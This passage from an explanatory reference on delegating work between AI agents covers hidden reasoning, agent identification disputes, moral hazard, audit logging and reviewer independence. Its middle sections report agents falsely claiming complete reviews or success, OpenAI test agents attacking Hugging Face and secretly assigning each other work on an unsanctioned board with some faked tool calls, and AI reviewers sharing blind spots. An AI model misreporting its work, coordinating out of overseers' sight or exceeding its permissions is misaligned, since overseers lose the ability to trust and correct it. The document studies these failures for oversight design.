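The monitoring argument supports leaving the chain of thought untrained and gives OpenAI a reason not to display it to everyone. It does not explain why a business customer with its own safety team should not be able to read it. The commercial reason explains that restriction better. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected at the time that hiding how a model had evaluated a complex prompt was a step backwards for people building on the model.

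There is good evidence that reasoning text is valuable to a competitor. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 56.7%. Part of the gain came from a technique that makes the model think for longer, and the training may mostly have drawn out skills the model already had. Even so, the result gives providers reason to worry about releasing millions of such examples.

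Training one model on another's output is called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using output to build competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. These accusations come from a competitor rather than an independent investigator. If they are accurate, they also show that hiding a model's original reasoning gives limited protection, because a rival can still learn from its answers and reconstructed reasoning.

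Since 2025, the three American companies have handled reasoning in similar ways. OpenAI's developer interface offers summaries and can return the reasoning itself in encrypted form. Anthropic showed the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but moved to summaries with its Claude 4 models that May, saying this would prevent misuse. It told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team, so they had to negotiate access. Google's Gemini interface offers thought summaries along with "thought signatures", which are encrypted representations of the model's reasoning.

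Encrypted reasoning lets a model continue a job without the provider having to store the conversation. Suppose the booking agency has built its agent on such a model. The model reasons about the traveller's request and asks to search for fares. The provider sends the agency this tool call along with an encrypted block containing the reasoning. The agency's program runs the search and sends back the fares with the same block, which the provider decrypts so that the model can continue. The agency holds a copy of the reasoning but cannot read it. It also pays for the reasoning by length, although it cannot check the length by reading the text.

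The agency therefore can't show the traveller the model's full reasoning even if it wants to. It can disclose its own prompts, its tools and perhaps a summary, but the rest belongs to a supplier the traveller has never dealt with.

### What the delegating agent may hide

Both sides in a handoff may keep secrets. The traveller's agent may conceal who the traveller is, why they are going, why it chose this agency and how much they would pay.

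Identity is the easiest of these to disclose in stages. An agency can search for flights without the traveller's name, though it needs the name to issue a ticket. Meta (2026) describes a similar arrangement for payments by Muse, its personal agent. A payment service generates a single-use card number, so the shop gets paid without seeing the user's real card. A delegating agent can also give the agency the traveller's age or luggage requirements without sharing the rest of the traveller's profile.

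A traveller may want to hide the purpose of a trip because it reveals how badly they need it. Someone flying to a funeral, for example, can't easily wait for a lower fare. But some providers need to know the purpose in order to refuse harmful work, and a user can hide a harmful plan by splitting it into tasks that look harmless. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found that people could complete harmful tasks by sending the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model and the harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. A customer can therefore reasonably withhold their purpose when buying a flight, but not when ordering dangerous chemicals.

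A provider can also benefit from knowing why it was chosen. If the agency learns that it was the only one with seats on 14 November, it has little reason to offer a discount. The traveller's agent may withhold its reasons from the agency, but not from the traveller. If it chose the agency because of a referral fee, it owes the traveller that information.

The traveller's maximum price is the clearest case, because the cost of revealing it can be calculated. Suppose the agency can obtain a seat for 100 euros and makes a single offer that the traveller can accept or refuse. From experience, it expects one third of travellers to have a limit of 110 euros, one third 130 and one third 150. It can't tell which limit a particular traveller has, and travellers accept any price up to their limit.

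| Price offered | Chance of a sale | Profit if it sells | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €110 | 3 in 3 | €10 | €10.00 |
| €130 | 2 in 3 | €30 | €20.00 |
| €150 | 1 in 3 | €50 | €16.67 |

The agency does best by asking for 130 euros. A traveller with a limit of 150 euros accepts and pays 20 euros less than that. If the traveller's agent includes the limit in its request, the agency can ask for 150 euros instead, and the traveller pays 20 euros more.

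Keeping the limit secret can also prevent a sale. A traveller with a limit of 110 euros refuses the offer of 130 and gets no seat, although the agency could have sold one profitably at 110. Disclosure would save that sale, but the traveller would pay their full limit and the agency would take all the gain. Disclosing the limit does less harm when agencies compete, because another agency that can obtain the same seat for 100 euros can undercut an offer of 150.

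This creates a problem for the audit of the business-class ticket, which used the `max_price_eur` field to show that the fare was too high. The traveller's agent could keep the true limit in its own log, ask the agency for a quote and approve the purchase only if the quote is within the limit. An auditor could then compare the limit with the fare without the agency ever having seen the limit. But the agency would no longer be responsible for respecting a limit it never received, so the traveller's agent would be at fault if it approved a fare of 640 euros.

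### Amazon and Meta's shopping agent

A delegating agent might also hide that it is an agent. In A2A, the operators on both sides know that programs are exchanging messages. Meta's Muse, released in the United States on 8 September 2026, can instead fill in forms in a browser as a person would, so a website's operator may not know that software is doing the shopping. Amazon blocked Muse from its store on 20 September.

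Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Muse after asking Meta to remove the store from it. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes the warning users saw, which refers to "an unauthorized AI agent". Deutscher (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and could open account pages and purchase histories when a user asked. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Amazon thought Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

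Amazon's terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, require an agent to include "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string, a line of text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. The agent must not disguise its activity, and it must leave if Amazon asks. Amazon made similar demands of Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains a shopping agent. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of using Comet to "covertly intrude" into the store. In a statement on the dispute, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which work openly with the businesses whose products they sell.

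Meta had already described Muse's safeguards in its launch announcement. According to Meta, the agent can use a password without seeing it, because the password sits in separate secure storage. This is compatible with Amazon's claim about credentials, since Meta's system can still store the password. Meta also said that a second agent, called Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, that Muse asks the user before making a purchase, and that the user can inspect a complete audit trail. Deutscher notes that Meta could in theory still reach data in users' Muse accounts, though it was testing a version that would prevent this. The launch announcement does not address whether Muse should tell a shop that it is an agent.

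Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. If a customer may look at an order and buy a product, software acting for that customer may do the same. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, argues more fully that a browser works for its user, who may already use it to block advertisements or translate a page without asking the website. Websites have long used identification strings to treat some browsers worse, and browser makers have responded by disguising theirs. Chrome's string contains the names of other browsers, and Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string instead of its own. If a shop can make agents identify themselves and then ban them, another site could do the same to browsers that block advertisements.

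Amazon has a commercial reason to turn agents away, because they can skip the sponsored products that fill many of its search pages. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts Amazon's advertising business at 68.6 billion dollars, nearly a tenth of its annual revenue. By late November, Meta and Amazon were discussing a deal, and Herrera's sources said advertising and search results were two of the main issues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Security may have been a real concern, but better password storage alone would not settle a negotiation over advertising.

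Amazon's own programs mostly follow its rule on identification. Amazon says its feature for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends. Amzn-User, a program that fetches web pages to answer customers' questions, also identifies itself. But Amazon says Amzn-User may not obey every instruction in robots.txt, the file that sets out where automated visitors may go on a site, because a user can trigger its visits. That reasoning resembles Perplexity's, though reading a public page is much less intrusive than buying something through a private account.

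A name in a text string proves little about who sent it. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares it to having visitors state their names at an unmonitored door, since any program can send any name. The author adds that when an agent uses its owner's login, nothing distinguishes its decisions from the owner's. If Muse misread a request, Amazon's order history would still record the purchase as the customer's, and an auditor who trusted that record would blame the customer for Muse's mistake.

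A US appeals court ruled against Amazon in the Perplexity case in August 2026, but Amazon has since filed an amended complaint, so the dispute remains unsettled (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). People can be open about using an agent without accepting every ban on agents. A shop can have a good claim to know that software is placing an order without having a good claim to refuse the order merely because the software ignores advertisements. Muse could also identify itself without revealing its user's price limit or reasons for buying.

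### What is most defensible to hide

The ranking below is this reference's own. It lists what one side of a handoff might hide from the other, from most to least defensible, based on a comparison of what secrecy protects with what the other side loses.

1. Reasoning and prompts come first. They are easy to copy and may contain other customers' data, and the client can check many results without them. The case weakens when a rule depends on why an agent acted, as with a ban on favouring fares that pay a commission.

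2. The model and suppliers are somewhat harder to justify hiding. Their names can reveal commercial arrangements and help attackers choose a technique, but they are much less valuable to a copyist than the prompts. A client may also need them to find out where its data goes, or whether the agent it uses to check the work runs on the same model and may make the same mistakes.

3. Re-delegation passes the client's task, and often its data, to a party the client did not choose. A provider may have a fair reason to keep a subcontractor's name confidential, since the client could otherwise go to it directly next time. It has little reason to hide that a subcontractor exists. If the booking agency says nothing about the airline's agent, the traveller does not even know that there is another record to ask for.

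4. Actions with outside effects include charging a card, reserving a seat and sending an email in someone's name. The client may have to pay for them or undo them, and a record that omits them can't support an audit. A provider can keep its searches and discarded drafts private more easily, although blocked attempts to act may matter when someone investigates a breach.

5. The fact of being an agent is the least defensible thing to hide. Disclosing it gives away no prompt and no customer's data, while concealing it makes the other side's record wrong from the first entry and removes any reason to ask about the other four. A hidden charge may do more immediate harm, so the order of the last two places is debatable. The best exception is a person who depends on an agent to use a website, perhaps because of a disability, and whom the site would shut out if the agent identified itself.

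## The case that black-box delegation weakens oversight

A client who sees only the request and the result must trust the provider for everything in between. The provider pays for those hidden steps, so it saves money by skipping some of them. Critics of opaque agents argue that this arrangement weakens the client's position even when every message is valid and nobody has bad intentions.

### Hidden work and moral hazard

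Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the client) pays an agent (here the provider) to act for it. Moral hazard arises when the provider's effort affects the result but the client cannot observe it and so cannot pay for it directly.

Suppose a booking agency can handle a traveller's request carefully, by searching every fare database and rechecking the booking, or quickly, by taking the first plausible fare. Suppose also that the traveller pays a fee of 10 euros, but only if the ticket is satisfactory.

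| Method | Cost to the agency | Chance of a satisfactory ticket | Average fee | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | €4 | 95% | €9.50 | €5.50 |
| Quick | €1 | 80% | €8.00 | €7.00 |

The agency earns 1.50 euros more per booking by cutting corners, even though the traveller pays the agency nothing for a bad ticket. If a bad ticket costs the traveller 40 euros to put right, the traveller loses an average of 8 euros per booking with the quick method and 2 euros with the careful one. The careful method would therefore save the traveller 6 euros per booking and cost the agency an extra 3.

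The traveller could fix this with a warranty. If the agency receives 11 euros for a satisfactory ticket and pays a penalty of 10 euros for a bad one, it earns 5.95 euros on average with the careful method and 5.80 with the quick one, so the traveller doesn't need to see which method it uses. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring an agent who is risk neutral, meaning one who cares only about average income. A large agency with thousands of bookings is close to risk neutral.

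Even if a small agency books carefully, bad luck would make it owe the penalty on one booking in 20. It might demand a higher fee for taking that risk, or be unable to pay the penalty. Information about the agency's work helps because it allows a smaller penalty.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when such information helps. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run, but the owner sees only how long it actually runs. With the numbers he chose, the best contract based on running time alone produces half the effort that the owner would get by observing the work. The machine may also fail because of a part the repairman doesn't control. If the owner can tell which part failed, a better contract pays the repairman more when that part was the cause.

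His general result is now called the informativeness principle. Let x be the outcome, y an additional signal, a the hidden action, and f(x, y; a) the probability of seeing x and y together when the agent takes action a. The signal is worthless if, for every action,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The action appears only in h, which does not contain the signal y, so someone who already knows the outcome learns nothing more about the action from the signal. If f cannot be split this way, a contract that uses the signal can make both sides better off, however noisy the signal is. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists believe this is the most robust result in work on moral hazard.

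The fare databases' logs could provide such a signal. Suppose they show a full search for 90% of careful bookings and 30% of quick ones, because some records go missing and some quick searches happen to be thorough. Paying the agency a little over 5 euros more when the logs show a full search would make care worthwhile, whereas a bonus based on the ticket would have to exceed 20 euros. A "completed" status message from the agency adds nothing, because the agency can send it after either method.

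Holmstrom's principle assumes that the signal is free and does not show how much the signal is worth. He suggests that principals can save money by checking only after a bad outcome, or at random. If checks are precise and the penalty is high, even a very small chance of a check can be enough. The economic argument therefore supports giving someone access to the provider's records, but does not require the client to watch every step.

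Paying for reported effort would be worse than paying for results. Model providers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and customers cannot see how the model divided its output into tokens. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, but the provider reports four and charges double. The paper proposes charging by the character instead, since customers can count characters.

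In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) modelled a provider that secretly chooses both a model and how many tokens to spend on a task. The client pays the provider a share of the output's value. In their standard case, the provider uses the cheaper model until its share reaches a threshold, then switches to the better one. A client can therefore get the better model without seeing which one the provider used, although it may have to offer a larger share than it otherwise would. Sreenivas and Larson assume that the client can measure the output's quality, which is often the hardest part of checking an agent's work.

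### Valid messages that misreport the work

An agent's report can fit its schema and still describe work the agent never did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The researchers asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, then compared each final report with a record of what the agent had opened. A single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened.

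The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although all the files would have fitted in each model's context. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the report was misleading. In most of the misleading reports the agent claimed a complete review, and in the rest it did not mention the unopened files. Nobody had told the agents to conceal anything, and their instructions included explaining how they had scoped the review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

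When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use sub-agents, the models covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. The researchers also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on a sub-agent's claims to the user without verifying them. The study used long reading tasks in which an agent can easily skip material, so its rates probably don't apply to booking a flight.

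Some misreports are closer to carelessness. In one test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a success message that the researchers had forged, and said the job was finished without checking the order. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project.

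Defenders of opacity reply that clients should check results instead of trusting reports. In both of these cases, the client could have done so by looking up the order or opening the project. A traveller can likewise confirm a reservation with the airline. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes the ability to check results a condition of delegation. It proposes that the delegating agent divide a task until each part has a result that someone can verify.

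A file review is harder to check because "no defects found" looks the same whether the agent read the file or skipped it. The client can still estimate the agent's reliability without seeing its method by planting a few defects, as Smyth and colleagues did, and counting how many the agent finds. Clients can also share their experiences, which gives providers a reputation to protect. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Ratings also miss failures that clients never notice, such as a false report that a file was reviewed.

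There is some evidence that records of an agent's actions can reveal failures that its final message hides. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that operated simulated personal apps. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Confident language or long sequences of actions often misled AI judges. A detector that used the sequence of calls to the apps did much better, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It worked without the agents' reasoning but needed a list of their calls, which a provider normally keeps private.

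### Work passed on without notice

Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the job to C. A has no contract with C and cannot judge C's competence if B does not disclose C's involvement. Misunderstandings can also grow along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current models tend to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it.

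A provider can make a similar change on its own by using a cheaper model than the one it advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a researcher whose findings could be invalid because a weaker model had secretly produced the data. If the provider switches models for only some requests, no single answer will reveal it.

Clients can sometimes detect a substituted model from outside. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that sends 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in charges, and looks for answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor needs a local copy of the advertised model to score the answers, and the tests covered two openly available models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that estimates what share of answers comes from a substitute. Its estimate was 0.53 when a substitute wrote every answer and 0.04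 when the provider had only adjusted the randomness of the original model. The audit could therefore detect a substitution, but it understated its extent by almost half. Both methods test a model's answers, and the comparison would be harder for an agent because its prompts and tools also affect what it writes.

Agents may also give one another work through channels that nobody approved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Agents assigned one another tasks there, and those that accepted a task often passed parts of it on. Of 30 randomly sampled runs, nine had received work traceable to a single coordinating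 agent. Because the agents were supposed to work in isolation, a log of sanctioned handoffs would have contained none of this.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these exchanges. OpenAI gave them a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and raw reasoning from one agent's run. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could establish which agents took part, which assigned work to which, and roughly when.

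The reconstruction had gaps. METR estimates that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some communication took place elsewhere, and many transcripts were missing small pieces. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, all of them apparently small tests. The material was also so long that the investigators had to rely on other AI agents to read much of it, and those agents made mistakes.

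This was an extreme case. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident does not show how often commercial agents would behave this way. But the investigators got as far as they did because OpenAI ran every agent and agreed to share the transcripts. If the agents had belonged to a dozen companies, no single company could have supplied all the transcripts.

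The usual defense of undeclared re-delegation is that people accept it from human contractors. Someone who hires a builder may never learn who supplied the wiring, and will expect the builder to fix it if the lights fail. Tomašev and colleagues apply the same rule to agents. If A delegates to B, B re-delegates to C, and C's work causes a loss, A claims from B under their contract and B claims from C. B also checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it, so A has to trust only B's ability to supervise.

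This is a good answer for the traveller's ticket, because a refund from the agency would make up for most of the harm, whoever caused it. A refund is much less useful if the agency's unnamed subcontractor has leaked the traveller's passport details. The comparison with builders also leaves out the licences and inspections that protect a client who knows little about wiring.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

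A client who doubts one agent's work can ask a second agent to review it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and both miss 10%. More generally, when each reviewer misses a share p of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

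p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, 4.5% of errors get past both. A client who assumed the misses were independent would expect only 1%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured 0.39 as the average correlation between the errors of nine models judging the same items. The nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The correlation may be different in another task.

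The receiving agents' cards and messages don't show whether two reviewers run on the same model. Two companies could use one supplier's model to build review agents with different names and prompts. A client that paid for both would believe it had two independent opinions.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

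In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A client who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Requiring providers to name their models would therefore help clients avoid the worst combinations, but clients would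 still overestimate the value of a second opinion.

Clients can do more by giving both reviewers the same work with planted errors and counting how many errors both miss, which doesn't require access to either method. They would need to repeat the test periodically, since a provider can change its model without notice. A check that uses no language model is better where one exists. For example, the airline's reservation system will still show the actual booking if an AI agent misreads it. Human reviewers who trained together can also share blind spots, but a client can ask them where they trained.

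### A cancel button without a warning

An A2A client can ask to cancel a running task, but it often cannot tell when it should. Suppose the agency's agent searches fares for 40 seconds and then buys the business-class ticket. The traveller's agent receives the status "working" throughout the search, whether the other agent is comparing economy fares or is about to spend 640 euros. The next status is "completed", and by then the ticket has been bought and cannot be cancelled.

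Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the outcome after the work is done and monitoring the process, including intermediate steps and the resources used. They consider process monitoring essential for long or critical tasks. In their framework, the right response to a problem depends on whether the action can be undone. A delegating agent can automatically reassign a failed search, but an irreversible failure calls for stopping the task at once or alerting a person. The delegating agent also needs some idea of what went wrong, because it might retry with an incompetent provider but should cut off a malicious one. Tomašev and colleagues argue that opacity makes incompetence hard to tell from malice.

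The person in charge can end up responsible without having real control. Tomašev and colleagues call an arrangement a "moral crumple zone" when a human expert has no meaningful influence on the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame. A manager who approves an agent's purchases after seeing only the statuses "working" and "completed" is in much the same position.

The best reply is that the client can control the dangerous step without seeing the ones before it. A 150-euro limit on the payment card would have blocked the 640-euro charge, whatever reasoning led the agency's agent to attempt it. The client could also require its approval for any non-refundable purchase, or buy only tickets that it can cancel within a day. These measures work well when the client can identify the dangerous actions in advance and controls the card, account or permission that they require. They work less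 well if the receiving agent causes harm using its own access, such as by sending the client's data to another company.

More information would not always help. Tomašev and colleagues point out that checking long reasoning traces tires people and makes them worse at finding errors. People may also start approving requests without reading them if an agent asks too often. A person who oversees several agents probably needs a warning before each irreversible action more than a full view of every step.

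Clients of human contractors cannot watch every step either, but a builder works for weeks, and the client can inspect the work before the walls are closed up. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. But it also notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, which arguably makes their actions easier to follow than a person's.

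### What researchers of agent governance ask for

Researchers were asking for such records before A2A existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses real-time monitoring, activity logs, and agent identifiers, which would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one it is. In the flight example, an identifier could reveal that the airline's agent took part, monitoring could flag a fare above the limit before the purchase, and a log could help settle the complaint. The paper also considers how these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A company that collected logs from many agents would learn a great deal about what their users buy and plan.

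Tomašev and colleagues want the two sides to agree on monitoring before work begins, including how often the receiving agent will report and who may inspect its data. If the data is private, a trusted service could confirm progress without sharing the raw logs. They also propose "liability firebreaks" in long chains, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. For work that is hard to verify, the provider would deposit money that it could lose if the client successfully challenged the result. The paper does not test these design proposals in a working market.

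According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that when agents misbehave, outside investigators should be able to learn which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether agents deceived people or colluded. Investigators should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. This is far more than a client could expect to see in a handoff, but METR wants it for independent investigators after a serious incident, so providers would not have to open their agents to customers or competitors.

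Tomašev and colleagues accept that contracts and verification can cost more than a short, low-risk task is worth, and they would let such tasks bypass most of the process. They also worry that competition will push providers to skip expensive checks, leaving poorer users with the least reliable service. They propose a minimum level of verification that providers cannot drop for certain kinds of task. Booking a 150-euro flight is a small job, but it is also a financial transaction, one of their two examples of tasks that need this minimum.

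## Whether a complete log shows under whose authority an agent acted

Suppose a provider logs every typed call its agents make, with the arguments, the time and the result, and gives the whole log to an auditor. The auditor can see what each agent did, but will find it harder to tell whose instructions the agent was following, because an agent often works on several jobs at once and the calls for all of them go into the same log.

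A traveller might ask an agent to book a flight and, a minute later, to move a hotel reservation. The agent then opens the traveller's passport details. If the traveller allowed this for the flight but not for the hotel, an auditor needs to know which job the agent was doing, and the log may not show it.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that nobody can reliably fill this gap afterwards from ordinary logs. Both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, so the flight and the hotel are two delegations, even though the same traveller gave both to the same agent.

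### Events, causes and authority

Their model starts with a set of events, E. Each event has attributes, such as who acted, what they did, which resource they used and when. A causal relation, R_causal, links events to the events they caused. The events and this relation form the causal graph, G_exec = (E, R_causal), which is roughly what a trace stores.

The model also has a set of delegations, D, and an authority relation, R_auth ⊆ D × E. The pair (d, e) belongs to R_auth if event e took place under delegation d. Ordinary logs contain the events, their attributes and at least some of the causal links, but not R_auth.

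Causal links between logged events don't show under whose authority an agent acted. An agent that retries a failed fare search an hour later may start a new trace, even though it is still working on the same request. A single trace can also contain calls made under several delegations, for example when an agent passes part of a job to another agent with narrower authority.

Mishra and Sharad's Proposition 2.1 concerns logs whose event attributes do not encode delegation. For any such log, at least two different authority relations are consistent with exactly the same record. The proof takes two or more events and two delegations, d₁ and d₂:

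1. Choose a group of events S that is neither empty nor the whole of E. Assign S to d₁ and all other events to d₂. This gives R_auth.
2. Choose a different group S′ and do the same. This gives R′_auth.
3. The two relations differ, but the log is (E, R_causal, attr) in both cases, because nothing in it depends on the authority relation.

An auditor who has only the log therefore cannot identify the true relation. The number of candidates grows quickly. Six events and two delegations that each cover at least one event give 2⁶ − 2 = 62 candidates.

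### The six events

Mishra and Sharad illustrate the proposition with an agent that works under two delegations at once. The agent uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for shared documents, and its six events fall into two traces, T_A and T_B. Mishra and Sharad suggest two ways to assign the events to the delegations. One assigns every event in T_A to delegation d₁, and the other assigns everything the agent did in Drive to d₁.

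| Event | Action | Trace | Assigned by trace | Assigned by tool | With e₃ moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read r₁ in Drive | T_A | d₁ | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₂ | Read r₂ in Slack | T_B | d₂ | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₃ | Read r₃ in Drive | T_A | d₁ | d₁ | d₂ |
| e₄ | Read r₄ in Confluence | T_B | d₂ | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₅ | Post r₅ in Slack | T_B | d₂ | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₆ | Write r₆ in Drive | T_A | d₁ | d₁ | d₁ |

The two assignments in the published example are the same. T_A contains exactly the events that happened in Drive, so both methods assign e₁, e₃ and e₆ to d₁. The example therefore does not show two different assignments that fit the same log.

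The proof doesn't rely on the example, and moving one event repairs the example, as in the last column. Suppose r₃ is a salary file that the agent may read under d₁ but not under d₂. The log is the same whether e₃ belongs to d₁ or d₂. If it belongs to d₁, the agent did nothing wrong. If it belongs to d₂, the agent read a file it had no permission to use for that job, and may have used it for the Slack post that followed.

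### When the log names the delegation

The proposition stops applying as soon as each event has an attribute that names its delegation. Call this attribute del(e). The authority relation is then simply

R_auth = {(del(e), e) : e ∈ E}

and an auditor can read it from the log. Mishra and Sharad have therefore found a missing field rather than a limit on what logs can show, much as Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 says that a log cannot decide a rule without the fields the rule uses.

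Even if the log has no delegation field, other attributes can help an auditor match events to delegations. If the two delegations came from different people and the log records the person behind each call, the auditor can separate them. If only d₁ allowed the agent to use Drive, and the access controls worked, every Drive event belongs to d₁. A separate credential for each delegation would have the same effect as naming the delegation in the log, if the log records which credential the agent used.

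The proposition also rules out only certainty, since the timing of calls and the contents of files may still make one assignment far more likely than another. An informed guess may be enough for a developer looking for a bug, but it is weak evidence for making a booking agency refund a 640-euro ticket.

A delegation field is useful only if it is accurate. If agents fill it in themselves, a faulty or hijacked agent can record its actions under somebody else's delegation. An auditor would then find a clear but incorrect record of who authorized those actions.

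### Whether a session identifier is enough

Many systems already attach a session or task identifier to each event, but Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why an auditor can't rely on these identifiers to group events into jobs. Agents in different systems each start their own session, so one job breaks into unconnected pieces. Retries and changes of plan can create further sessions within a single agent. And a flat identifier doesn't record lineage, meaning which delegation gave rise to which.

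These objections hold for session identifiers as most software creates them, but not for one that every agent passes on. If the traveller's software creates an identifier when the traveller makes the request, and every later agent copies it onto each call, retry and re-delegation, then it links all the records of the job, however many sessions the agents open. A session identifier used this way is in effect a delegation identifier.

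To show lineage, a log also needs the identifier of each parent delegation. A single copied identifier links everything that happened because of the traveller's request, but doesn't separate what the traveller allowed the agency to do from what the agency allowed the airline to do. Software for Drupal, a system for running websites, already records something similar for calls between agents. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, the software's events carry an identifier for the conversation, one for the agent's current run and, since July 2026, one for the run of the agent that called it. A developer can rebuild the whole tree of calls from these identifiers, but they don't show what the user permitted.

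Mishra and Sharad nearly concede the point in their own rules. They allow a sub-agent to inherit its parent's delegation identifier instead of receiving a new one, and their minimal format makes the parent field optional. They argue more convincingly that an identifier needs rules about who may create it, how it connects to an authenticated person and what its absence means, but the same rules could apply to a carefully managed session identifier.

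### A gateway that records the delegation

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation when the agent acts, so that nobody has to infer it later. A gateway would record it in a shared event format, the Common Information Model (CIM). They set four requirements for CIM and judge that neither ordinary audit logs nor traces in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, fully meet them.

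| Requirement | What the record must do | Audit logs | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent delegation | Tie every event to a lasting delegation identifier | No | Partly: it can carry one but does not define it |
| Authority separate from causes | Let one delegation cover several traces, and one trace contain several delegations | No | No |
| Closure | Link each re-delegation to its parent, so that one search finds the work done under both | No | No |
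| Common terms | Describe actions and resources the same way for every tool | Partly | Partly |

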